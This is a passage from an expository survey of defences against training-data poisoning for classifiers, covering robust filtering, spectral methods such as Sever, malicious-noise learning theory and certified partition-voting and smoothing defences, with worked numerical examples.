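On the reviews, by contrast, adding just 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true class centres. Steinhardt and colleagues blame the tens of thousands of words that have little to do with whether a review is positive. These words widen the region that the filter allows without moving the two classes further apart, which leaves an attacker plenty of room to place poisoned points that the filter will accept.

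The stronger attacks of 2018, invented after the bounds were calculated, hardly affected the result for the digits. This is the best evidence for bounding a whole class of attacks. But the bounds are approximate, because they assume that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data and that the filter removes few clean examples that matter. The calculation also needs a clean dataset, which a defender may not have in practice. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offer it as a way to compare defences at the design stage, not as a certificate for a classifier already in use.

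### When the attacker moves the filter

Defenders seldom know the true class centres. They usually estimate them from the training data, so an attacker can shift the estimates by poisoning that data. Suppose the filter in the small example uses estimated means, and an attacker plants five points at 15 with the label A. The mean of A moves from 3 to 9. All five planted points are within 6 of the new mean, so the filter keeps them and discards the genuine points at 1 and 2. A learner that minimises hinge loss on the remaining data assigns everything to A, which is wrong for half the clean points. A filter with the true means would have discarded all five planted points.

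The same thing happened with real images when Steinhardt and colleagues replaced the true centres with estimated ones. The digits were still safe with up to 5% planted data, but with 30%, an attack raised the test error to 40%, though the bound with true centres had been 7%. The error on the dog and fish photographs rose from 1% to 22%.

A filter is part of a secure design only if its designers have limited the harm that any examples getting through can do, including by shifting the filter itself. Otherwise, they are just hoping that whatever gets through is harmless. Later methods such as Sever try to limit this harm by removing examples according to how strongly they pull on the learned rule. Inspecting the finished classifier can't replace these protections, because under standard cryptographic assumptions an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test will find.

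### When the threat model is wrong

A guarantee against one class of attacks offers little protection if the real attack belongs to another. Steinhardt and colleagues consider attackers who add examples, so their bounds don't cover someone who edits existing records. The bounds also limit only average error, which an attacker with a single target may not need to raise.

Nelson's main experiments make the reasonable assumption that users label every attack message as spam, but this assumption can fail. To test what happens when it does, Nelson combined the headers of spam emails with harmless text that a user might well accept as legitimate. Once such messages made up about 1% of the training data, SpamBayes missed more than 80% of the attacker's later spam, up from about 10%.

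Defenders who only react to attacks also make assumptions, but they usually don't write them down. An explicit threat model gives outsiders a chance to spot a missing case before an attacker does. Even so, a guarantee based on that model no longer applies if its assumptions turn out to be false.

Other critics object that the imagined attacker is too strong. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, the attacker knows the learner, the clean training data and even the test set. Steinhardt and colleagues justify similar assumptions with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Nelson accepts the principle but warns that studying only an all-powerful attacker could make learning look hopeless, and recommends measuring the damage at several levels of attacker knowledge.

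Koh and colleagues let the attacker plan for one strength of penalty on large weights while the defender used another. When the defender used a tenth of the penalty the attacker expected and filtered by distance from the class centre, their most reliable attack still caused an error of 22% on the Enron emails. But all their attacks worked less well against the filter based on loss when the defender switched to a different loss or training procedure. Secrecy helped in that case, though a defender could hardly have relied on it.

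### What protection costs

Nelson's defence for SpamBayes discarded about 3% of harmless messages. With the defence, the filter recognised 95% of legitimate mail instead of 97%, but 87% of spam instead of 80%, apparently because some ordinary messages had been making it less accurate. The defence has to train and compare several classifiers for every new message. It may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they look unlike the old kinds, which is the usual danger of discarding rare but correct examples.

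For the network detector, Nelson describes a replacement called Antidote that is less sensitive to extreme traffic. It roughly halved the success rate of the poisoning attacks but was slightly less effective on clean data. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack, since a classifier that looks better on clean data may fall behind as the attack grows stronger.

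How often attacks occur matters as much as how strong they are. The Enron filter has an error of 3% normally and 24% under attack, so if attackers poison a share p of the training rounds, its average error is 3 + 21p per cent. A hypothetical robust learner with an error of 5% in both cases would do better on average once p is above 2/21, or about one round in ten. For the handwritten digits, ordinary filters already keep the error near 1% at the same budget, so a robust learner that added two percentage points of error would do worse however often attacks occurred.

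This calculation treats p as fixed and all errors as equally bad. In practice, people attack more often when attacks work, which strengthens the case for protection. A lost contract bid also does more harm than an unwanted advertisement, so a designer should weight errors by their consequences.

Some precautions reduce accuracy without improving security. Koh and colleagues found that a heavier penalty on large weights could make their support vector machine easier to poison, because a heavily restricted rule is less able to fit a small group of planted examples separately from the rest of the data.

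### Controlling where the data comes from

Keeping attackers away from the training data may take less work than building a learner that tolerates them. A company whose staff photograph and label all its training images can shut out strangers almost entirely. But many systems learn from product reviews, user feedback or insurance claims, and Steinhardt and colleagues point out that an attacker may need only a user account to contribute data. Spam filters are the hardest case, since they have to learn from mail that spammers send.

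Controlling even part of the training data can be valuable. The gap between the certified 7% error on the digits and the actual 40% arose entirely because the filter used poisoned class centres instead of true ones. A small trusted sample could provide estimates of the true centres that an attacker can't change, though they would be inexact. Nelson's defence also depends on trusted data, because it judges new messages by their effect on a quiz set with known labels.

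Records of who supplied each example also help to set the corruption budget. A guarantee that holds up to 3% corruption is of little use to someone who doesn't know how much of the data strangers could have written. Reaching 3% in the Enron training set takes 124 planted emails. If the filter learned from at most ten messages per sender, an attacker would need 13 addresses instead of one. Addresses are easy to get, so this limit makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it, and the learner must still withstand whatever 13 senders can do.

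Even complete control over the source leaves accidental errors in place, because trusted staff still mistake 4s for 9s.

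## Learners that limit the pull of outlying examples

A learner that must accept examples from untrusted sources can still limit how far those examples move its classification rule. Medians do this well when each input is a single number. But emails and images have hundreds or thousands of features, and limiting each example's influence protects much less there because many small pulls in the same direction add up. The more successful designs measure the combined pull of examples in the same direction.

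### Clipping, trimming and median-of-means

Clipping shrinks extreme values before the learner uses them. Suppose a designer knows that genuine values in the small example (class A at 1 to 5, class B at 9 to 13) lie between 0 and 14, and replaces anything larger with 14. The planted A at 61 then counts as 14. The mean of A rises only to 4.83, the cut moves from 7 to 7.92, and all ten clean points are still classified correctly. An attacker can respond by planting more points, but needs many of them. Twenty A's at 14 raise the mean of A to 11.8, past the mean of B, and only three clean points are then classified correctly.

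Clipping works far less well with many features. Suppose the data has 784 features, as in a 28-by-28 image, and every clean example has length 1, with all directions equally likely. A simple learner averages y·x over the training set, where the label y is +1 or −1, and uses the result as its weights. Most clean examples are nearly perpendicular to the true direction, so each adds only about 0.028 along that direction on average. A planted example that lies exactly along the true direction and has the wrong label adds −1. An attacker who supplies 2.8% of the data can therefore reverse the rule. Clipping examples to length 1 changes nothing, because the planted ones already have that length. Clipping gradients has the same weakness, since an example's hinge-loss gradient is never longer than the example itself. Klivans, Long and Servedio explain in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*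 (2009) that, on data like this with d features, plain averaging reaches an error of ε only if the share of bad examples is below roughly ε/√d.

Trimming means training a rule, discarding the examples with the largest loss, and training again. It relies on the first rule being good enough to give bad examples the largest losses. In the small example, the planted point at 61 makes a hinge-loss learner assign everything to A, so the genuine B's have the largest losses. Trimming discards one of them instead of the planted point, and another round discards another B. Choosing the rule and the discarded example together would remove the planted point, but that search is hard for the same reason that capped losses are hard to minimise.

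Median-of-means splits the data into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. It relies on bad examples reaching fewer than half of the groups. With 1,010 values in 101 groups of ten, 50 bad values can't move the result outside the range of the clean averages, but 51 can if each lands in a different group. Smaller attacks still shift the result. If the data are normally distributed and 30 bad values spoil 30 groups, it moves by about 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 for a plain median. This larger error can be worth accepting when the data are skewed, because a plain median can then be far from the mean even without an attack, and averaging within groups removes much of the skew.

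### Why small shifts add up

A designer can apply any of these rules to each feature separately, but the small errors left in each feature then combine. Vepakomma describes how an attacker can plant points that are far too high in every feature, causing the coordinate-wise median to have a total error proportional to ε√d, where ε is the share of bad data and d is the number of features.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the examples, treats the features together, but this doesn't necessarily help. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) note in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that its error can also grow with ε√d if all the outliers lie in the same direction.

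Discarding distant points fails because clean points are distant too. If each of 784 features has a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean example lies about 28 from the centre. An attacker can move the mean by 1.4 by putting 5% of the data at a single point 28 from the centre, and none of the planted examples will be unusually far away.

The Tukey median avoids the problem by having about half of the data on either side of it in every direction. For normally distributed data, its error depends on ε but not on d. But computing it is NP-hard in general, and a related method described by Diakonikolas and Kane takes time that grows like 2ᵈ, which is about 10²³⁶ for 784 features. Peter Huber complained in 1997 that the robust methods of the day couldn't handle a regression table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

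### Spectral filtering

In 2016, two teams found efficient ways to estimate a mean with an error that hardly grows with the number of features. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, developed one of these methods into a filter that runs on a laptop. It works as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the examples and their covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.
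2. Find the direction v with the largest variance (the matrix's top eigenvector).
3. If that variance is no larger than clean data could plausibly have, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each example x by (v · (x − mean))² and remove those with high scores.
5. Return to step 1.

Suppose the attacker above places 5,000 of the 100,000 examples at a single point, 28 from the clean centre. The clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction, but the planted examples raise the variance along the line towards them to about 38. Each planted example has a score of about 708, compared with an average of about 3 for the clean examples.

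One version of the filter draws its cutoff at random between zero and the highest score, so an example's chance of removal is proportional to its score. In this case it removes all 5,000 planted examples and about 400 of the 95,000 clean ones. The variance then falls back to about 1 and the filter stops. An attacker can make the filter take more rounds by spreading the planted examples over several directions. But whenever the variance is well above the clean level, bad examples account for most of the total score, so on average each round removes more bad examples than good ones.

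### Why harmful corruption shows up as variance

Let a share ε of the data be planted, and let the average planted example lie a distance D from the clean mean. The planted examples move the overall mean by s = εD. The gap between the two groups also adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them, which in terms of s is

added variance = s²(1 − ε)/ε

At ε = 5%, planted examples that move the mean by one standard deviation add 19 to a variance that should be 1, and scattering them around their average adds more. The filter may leave many bad examples in place, but together they do little harm because they can move the mean by at most √(εV/(1 − ε)), where V is the largest variance left after filtering.

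An attacker may also delete clean examples, and the filter removes some, so the full proof has to limit the effect of those losses. Diakonikolas and colleagues give two main bounds, which both hold with at least 90% probability given enough data. If the clean variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is at most a constant times σ√ε. If the clean data also have a known covariance and tails as thin as a normal distribution's, the error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε), with each variance scaled to 1. For ε = 5% and d = 784 features, √ε is 0.22 and ε√log(1/ε) is 0.09, whereas ε√d is 1.4.

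More data can't reduce these errors to zero. A clean distribution may have a share ε of its examples at a distance of σ/√ε from the rest. These examples shift the mean by σ√ε, and an attacker can delete them without leaving a trace. So under the same assumption about variance, no estimator can guarantee an error below a constant times σ√ε.

The experiments support the theory. With 10% bad data and 100 to 400 features, the filter's error was almost the same as the error from averaging only the clean examples. The errors of the plain mean, the geometric median and a filter based on distance all grew with the number of features. In another test, the team added noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, whose two main directions of variation resemble a map of Europe. The filter restored most of the map, although it also discarded some genuine data from countries with few samples, such as Turkey.

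The filter needs tuning because a direct implementation of the 2016 method often removed no outliers. The team adjusted the cutoff until the filter discarded roughly the share of data they knew to be bad. A defender who doesn't know that share has to guess it.

### Sever: filtering gradients

Most classifiers are trained by minimising a loss rather than by computing class means. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) adapted the filter to such classifiers by applying it to the gradient of each example's loss, which gives the direction and strength of that example's pull on the parameters. Sever trains a classifier in the usual way, computes every example's gradient at the trained parameters, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then removes the examples whose gradients lie furthest out along that direction and trains again.

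This works because the gradients of all the examples must average to zero once training has finished (ignoring any penalty on large weights). If the trained rule is bad for the clean data, the clean examples have an average gradient g that would improve it. If planted examples make up a fraction ε of the data, their average gradient must be −g(1 − ε)/ε to cancel this. At 1% of the data, they must pull 99 times as hard as the average clean example, in the opposite direction, so the gradients have a large variance along g.

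Sever's guarantee assumes that, for any parameters, clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. With a probability of at least 90%, Sever then finds parameters at which the average clean gradient has a norm of at most a constant times σ√ε, plus the base learner's imprecision. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features. If the loss is convex, a small gradient means that the loss is close to its minimum. A neural network's loss generally isn't convex, so a small gradient means only that further training on clean data would make little progress, which can also be true of a poor classifier.

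Sever's proven bound is loose even for linear classifiers. Under mild conditions on the inputs, its hinge or logistic loss exceeds the best possible by an amount of order ε^(1/4), which is about 0.3 when ε is 1%. An example with a hinge loss of 1 can be misclassified, so the bound guarantees little about accuracy. The evidence for Sever is therefore largely experimental.

In the main experiment, Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the Enron emails, where its error on clean data is 3%. They planted examples equal to up to 3% of the clean data, using 96 settings of an attack that gets past filters based on distance or loss. They compared Sever with no filter and with four filters that remove examples by distance from the mean, loss, gradient length, or the gradient's distance from the average gradient. With 1% planted, Sever's worst error was 7.34%, while the worst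 errors of the alternatives ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%.

With 3% planted data, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. Six attacks caused the high errors. Some of their planted examples were on the correct side of the first trained rule, so they had no loss and no gradient, and Sever could detect them only after it had removed others. Sever had run for two rounds, and adding a third cut the error to 7.4% or less on all six attacks. However, the team added that round after seeing the attacks, and the attacker had no chance to respond. The defender also knew how much planted data to expect. An attack designed specifically for Sever might do more damage than the best of the 96 ready-made settings.

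In the team's regression tests on synthetic and drug-discovery data, planted examples made the learner predict the same value for every input. Most of the simpler trimming filters then did worse than no filter, because they removed mainly genuine examples.

### Linear classifiers under malicious noise

For linear classifiers, theorists have also proved limits on the error rate itself. They usually assume malicious noise, for which Kearns and Li's limit on the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) at a target error of ε. Kearns and Li's efficient learner tolerates much less noise, roughly ε/d, where d is the number of features. It repeatedly draws small random samples from the training data to find one with no bad examples. At a target error of 10% with 784 features, it tolerates about one bad example in 8,000.

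To do much better, researchers had to make assumptions about the clean inputs. Klivans and colleagues assumed that these inputs are spread evenly over all directions and that the boundary passes through the origin. Their learner uses variance to find and remove outliers, then averages y·x over the remaining examples. It came seven years before the robust mean estimators of 2016. In the earlier example with 2.8% planted data, the attack raises the variance along the true direction to about 23 times its clean level, because all the planted examples point the same way.

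The learner tolerates noise of order ε²/log(d/ε). The number of features now hardly affects this limit, but halving the target error cuts the tolerable noise to about a quarter. The theorem describes growth rates and isn't a practical procedure for real datasets. With a million examples, the cutoff in the proof allows 138 times the clean variance, so it would let the attack with 2.8% through.

Klivans and colleagues also covered log-concave distributions, which include normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex shapes. For these, the average after filtering may be only slightly better than guessing. They improve it with a form of boosting that never gives any example much weight. The tolerable noise falls to about ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors.

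### Concentrating on the boundary

*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) raised the tolerable noise to a constant times ε for the same log-concave distributions, again with a boundary through the origin. This matches Kearns and Li's limit up to a constant factor.

The learner starts with a rough rule and improves it in rounds. In each round, it keeps only the examples in a narrow band around the current boundary and looks for a better rule among those close to the current one. These candidates classify nearly every input outside the band the same way, so the errors still worth correcting are inside it. A new rule that gets most of the band right cuts the overall error by a constant factor. The next round uses a narrower band, and about log(1/ε) rounds are enough to reach an error of ε.

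An attacker can put all the bad examples inside the band. If the band holds 5% of the clean examples and the attacker supplies 0.5% of the whole training set, about 9% of the examples in the band are bad. The learner can tolerate this because it needs only a moderately good rule there. The band never has to be much narrower than ε, so if the noise rate is well below ε, bad examples remain a minority in the band.

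Within the band, the learner minimises the hinge loss, with two changes. One is to divide the margin by a number τ that shrinks along with the band:

loss = max(0, 1 − y(w · x)/τ)

Without the first change, nearly every example in a narrow band would have a loss close to 1, whether or not the rule was right. The second change protects against a mislabelled example that lies close to the boundary but very far from the origin. Turning the rule slightly gives such an example an enormous loss, which can outweigh the losses of all the clean examples. The learner therefore gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weighted variance is small in every direction close to that of the current rule. Clean examples in a narrow band vary very little in those directions, so coordinated bad examples are easier to detect there than in the full dataset.

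Without the bands, hinge loss tolerates much less noise, with a limit of about ε²/√d when an attacker puts all the noise directly opposite the true direction. The bands also reduce the number of labels needed, because the learner uses labels only for the examples inside them. That number grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, so it may be feasible to have people check the labels carefully.

### When the classes are far apart

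Another line of work assumes a margin, meaning that every clean example lies at least γ from the true boundary. In *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, Long and Servedio proved that no learner that minimises a convex substitute for the error rate can tolerate a noise rate above a constant times εγ on every such distribution, where ε is the target error rate. Their own learner, which doesn't minimise a convex loss, tolerates slightly more noise.

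*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) assumes that the data have a margin and that the inputs come from a mixture of log-concave distributions. The learner weights examples to limit their variance, as Awasthi and colleagues do, and then minimises the weighted hinge loss once. It tolerates a fixed noise rate however small the target error is. This does not contradict Kearns and Li's limit, because their argument relies on a distribution on which two rules are equally plausible, and Shen's assumptions exclude that distribution.

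The fixed rate is 2⁻³², or about one bad example in four billion. For 784 features, the theorem requires trillions of training examples. Shen says the rate could be raised slightly, but this approach can't bring it close to one half. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends the fixed-rate result to rules that depend on only a few of many features, which can be learned from far fewer examples.

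The table shows how much malicious noise each efficient learner tolerates for a target error of ε. It omits constants except in Shen's rate and the limit in the last row.

| Learner | Assumption about clean inputs | Tolerable noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | None | ε/d |
| Plain averaging | Evenly spread directions | ε/√d |
| Klivans and colleagues | Evenly spread directions | ε²/log(d/ε) |
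| Awasthi and colleagues | Log-concave, equal variance in all directions | ε |
| Long and Servedio | Margin γ | εγ√log(1/γ) |
| Shen | Margin and log-concave mixture | 2⁻³² for any ε |
| Limit for any learner | None | ε/(1 + ε) |

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Log-concave distributions are smooth, but many real features are yes-or-no, such as whether an email contains a certain word. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) gave the first efficient robust learner of linear rules for uniformly random yes-or-no features. Earlier proofs assumed that inputs are thinly spread around every possible boundary, an assumption that fails when a few features carry most of the weight. The new learner identifies those features and treats the combined effect of the rest as roughly normally distributed noise.

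The algorithm tolerates nasty noise, in which the attacker sees the whole sample and replaces a share η of it. Its error is at most ε plus a fixed power of η. For wrong labels alone, the proof gives an exponent of only 1/25. At 1% noise, the guarantee is worse than guessing, because 0.01 to the power 1/25 is 0.83. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think the exponent can probably be improved.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, reduced the error of randomized classifiers under nasty noise to η + ε, the lowest possible, where η is the noise rate. Earlier efficient learners guaranteed 2η + ε at best. With 5% noise, the guaranteed error falls from about 10% to about 5%. The learner needs a clean, unlabelled sample of inputs as well as the corrupted training set.

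The method builds on an idea of Blanc's. For each candidate rule, the learner estimates how much of the data the attacker must have changed if that rule is the true one. It then looks for a classifier that disagrees with each candidate by no more than that amount. The true rule is one of the candidates, and the attacker changed at most a share η of the data, so the classifier's error is at most about η. Blanc proved that such a classifier exists but had no efficient way to find it. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues find it by repeatedly taking a weighted vote among the candidates, each time giving more weight to those that the vote disagrees with too often. The final classifier picks one of these votes at random.

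This method is efficient if the best-fitting rule can be found quickly, which is not the case for linear classifiers in general. For linear rules on normally distributed inputs, the method approximates the rules with polynomials instead. The running time is then about d^(1/ε²), where d is the number of features. This is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but with 784 features and ε = 10% it is about 10²⁸⁹ steps.

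### Computational limits

Finding the linear rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-hard, so these learners minimise surrogate losses or assume that the inputs have a convenient distribution. Shen notes that even doing slightly better than guessing is computationally hard if an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt and the inputs can have any distribution.

Learning an accurate linear rule can remain slow even with convenient inputs, such as uniformly random yes-or-no features. If the best linear rule disagrees with a share opt of the labels, the best known algorithm for achieving an error of opt + ε takes about d^(1/ε²) steps, where d is the number of features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite strong evidence that this is close to optimal, since a noticeably smaller exponent would also give a faster way to learn parity rules from noisy labels. Their own learner runs in polynomial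 time, but with a much weaker error guarantee.

Under Massart noise, each label flips with its own probability, up to a cap η. If the inputs are normally distributed and the boundary passes through the origin, efficient learners can reach an error of opt + ε. When the boundary may lie anywhere, the known efficient learners reach only η + ε, which can be much higher, according to *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026). No efficient learner that uses only averages of the data can close that gap. This doesn't rule out learners that use individual examples in other ways.

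## Learners that vote and certify each prediction

Sever and the robust linear learners limit how far bad examples can move a single rule, but their guarantees depend on assumptions about the clean data. A vote among separately trained classifiers needs no such assumptions. If each training example is used to train only one classifier, a bad example can change at most one vote, however extreme it is. The vote count then gives each prediction a certificate, which is a number of bad examples that cannot change it. The classifiers can be of any kind, including neural networks.

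### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this idea against attackers who can insert and delete training examples. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute a number from each training example (for images, the sum of the pixel values) and divide it by k. The remainder decides which of k parts the example joins.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
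3. Give each new input the class that gets the most votes from the k classifiers.

The number in the first step, called a hash, must depend only on the example. If the learner assigned examples to parts by their position in a file, an attacker could insert one at the top and move every other example to a different part. Training must also be repeatable, or a classifier might change its vote when its data hadn't changed. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each part before training and fix the random seeds.

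Suppose 50 classifiers vote on an input, 31 for A and 19 for B. Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, so at most one classifier changes its vote. At worst it switches from A to B, which narrows the gap by two. Six changes can produce a 25–25 tie. The prediction therefore withstands six changes if ties go to A, and five if they go to B. In general, the certificate is

(votes for the winner − votes for the rival − t) / 2, rounded down

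where t is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise. With several rivals, the smallest result counts. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. The 31–19 vote is therefore safe against only three altered examples.

The defender can use this certificate even if the dataset is already poisoned, because undoing an attacker's six changes takes only six changes. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool a classifier trained on clean data.

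### The accuracy lost to small parts

With k voters, no certificate can exceed k/2. More voters raise this limit, but each one trains on less data. The table shows the results on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still classified correctly and certified.

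| Dataset | Training examples | Voters | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

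Digits are easy enough to classify that a model trained on 50 examples makes a useful voter, and 1,200 of these mediocre voters are together right 96% of the time. Photographs are much harder. An ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 easily exceeds 90% accuracy, so a defender gives up more than 20 points of accuracy to withstand nine changes to the 50,000 training images. With 250 voters, the largest possible certificate is higher, but the voters are so weak that the median certificate falls.

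Most of this loss disappears if the attacker can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so a network can learn useful features from all of them without labels, and each voter needs its own labels only for the final step. With 1,000 voters on CIFAR-10, this version kept 89.0% accuracy, and its predictions for half the test images withstood 392 flipped labels. Levine and Feizi also tested an extreme version on the digits 1 and 7. They sorted the images into two clusters and gave each voter a single label, so the labels served only to name the clusters. Accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct prediction withstood 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels.

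Training many networks need not take longer than training one, because a network with less data can be smaller. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network by √k, because computation grows roughly with the square of width. On 1.28 million ImageNet images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, training 16 small networks took 2.9 hours in total, while training one large network took 5.3 hours. But classifying images took nearly six times as long, and 16 voters can never certify a prediction against more than eight changes.

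### Counting votes more carefully

The basic certificate assumes that every bad example turns a vote from the winner to the strongest rival, but often the attacker can't do that much. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) get a better estimate of the damage by training more classifiers on overlapping sets of data in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. For example, they might cut the data into 800 pieces and train 800 classifiers on 16 pieces each. Each classifier still sees a fiftieth of the data, and each example now reaches 16 classifiers, still a fiftieth of the total.

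A 31–19 vote among 50 classifiers corresponds to 496–304 among 800, a gap of 192. If the 16 classifiers that share a piece all favour A, a bad example in that piece can narrow the gap by 32, and the prediction withstands six changes, as before. If they split 10 to 6 in favour of A, only ten votes can move, the gap narrows by 20, and the prediction withstands nine. An attacker will pick the pieces whose classifiers favour A most, so the certificate counts the largest reductions first. The share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified rose by at most 3.1 percentage points on the digits, 3.9 on the photographs and 4.8 on the traffic signs.

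*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting so that the same classifiers can withstand more changed votes. Suppose 50 classifiers cast 20 votes for cat, 14 for dog and 16 for other animals. Cat's lead in a simple count withstands three changes. In a run-off, the 16 classifiers that chose other animals vote for cat or dog, whichever they scored higher. If ten of them prefer cat, it wins 30–20, a lead that withstands five changes. An attacker could also push cat out in the first round or get a third animal into the run-off, so the certificate is based on whichever attack requires the fewest changes.

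On CIFAR-10, the run-off raised the certified share by up to 3.1 points without extra training. With 50 voters and 15 or more changes, it beat a version of finite aggregation that took 32 times as much training. Clean accuracy fell slightly, because the run-off also counts voters that are unreliable on the input. Combining the run-off with better voters, each an average of 32 networks trained on the same part, produced a much larger gain. At 20 changes, the combination certified 47.6% of test images, compared with 19.9% for finite aggregation, though the run-off accounts for only a few points of that gain.

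All these methods assume that a single bad example can change a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many flipped labels each classifier can withstand. If changing each classifier's vote in the 31–19 example takes four flips, and ties go to A, an attacker must change seven votes, which takes 28 flips. The certificate therefore rises from six flips to 27.

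This can make fewer voters the better choice. In one setting on CIFAR-10, ten voters withstood 219 flipped labels for half of the correctly classified images, while 1,000 voters withstood 173. On the digits, 12 voters withstood 356 flips and 1,200 withstood only 82. In several tests, a single undivided model had higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same kind. The main calculations cover only flipped labels and are exact only for infinitely wide networks, but they suggest that much of the apparent benefit of many voters came from pessimistic counting.

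### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that the number of poisoned examples even the best learner can withstand depends on how much clean data a prediction needs. If the most data-efficient learner needs about n clean examples to get a particular input right, then no learner with N examples could withstand more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones. With 50,000 examples and a prediction that needs 1,000, the limit would be on the order of 50. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000, just enough to learn from, would contain one poisoned example on average.

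Partition voting would then be as good as any defence, up to a constant factor. Splitting N training examples into parts of n gives N/n voters, and if the right class leads by a fixed share of the votes, the certified number of corrupted examples is a fixed share of N/n. Because n stays the same for any one input as N grows, the conjecture would make the corrupted fraction the right measure for attacks on a single ordinary input.

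Wang and colleagues support the conjecture with proofs in three settings, for learners that have no built-in preference for a particular answer:

- **Naming groups:** The inputs already fall into k clear groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs of the order of k examples, and an attacker can defeat it by swapping two labels, which affects about 2/k of the data.
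- **Memorising:** There are m unrelated inputs, each with its own label. The learner needs of the order of m examples to meet the one that matters, and the attacker only has to corrupt the copies of that input, about 1/m of the data.
- **Normal distributions:** Each of k classes is spread evenly around a centre. The learner needs at least the order of k/Δ examples, and the attacker needs to corrupt about Δ/k of the data, where Δ is small if the input is almost equally far from the two nearest centres.

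The third result gives only a minimum for the clean data, and a learner may need far more, for example when labels are noisy. If an input is labelled A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time, a learner that takes the majority label needs about 4,100 examples to find the likelier label 90% of the time. With a million examples, N/n is about 240, yet an attacker would have to add about 20,000 B's to overturn the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as the labels approach an even split, so the conjecture seems to need labels that are mostly reliable.

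The conjecture also concerns attacks on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of attackers who want to lower overall accuracy, because the bad examples that spoil one prediction may not affect another.

It recommends looking for learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues trained their voters on automatically altered copies of the images, a standard way to learn more from a small dataset. Because each voter then needed less data, they could divide the data among more voters. At similar accuracy, the number of changes the vote could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

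### Adding random label errors on purpose

Voters can also all train on the full dataset if random noise hides the attacker's changes. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues developed this approach in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). In principle, the learner flips each label with a fixed probability q, trains a classifier, repeats this many times with fresh flips, and returns the most common prediction.

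Suppose there are two classes and q is 40%. A label of A stays A in 60% of the runs. If an attacker changes it to B, it becomes A in only 40% of them, so one changed label can shift the share of runs that predict a given class by at most 20 percentage points. If 95% of the runs predict A, two changed labels can't bring that share below 55%. Adding up the shifts in this way overstates the effect of several changes, and an exact calculation with the binomial distribution shows that the prediction withstands 17 changed labels. More noise protects against more changes, but it also makes the classifiers less accurate.

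Training thousands of networks on noisy labels would take a great deal of computation. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use linear classifiers on features learned without labels, which lets them calculate the result of the vote without running it. Partition voting with features learned the same way has since done better. Levine and Feizi report that half the CIFAR-10 test images withstood 175 label flips under smoothing and 392 under their partition method. On the ten digits, smoothing's clean accuracy was below 60%.

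### Privacy as protection from poisoning

Differential privacy, a standard for protecting the people whose records are in a dataset, also limits what an attacker can do. It requires a learner to use enough randomness that no single record has much effect on the result. If M is the learner, D and D′ are training sets that differ in one example, and S is any set of possible results, then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

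where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Changing r examples applies the bound r times, so no result can become more than e^(rε) times as likely.

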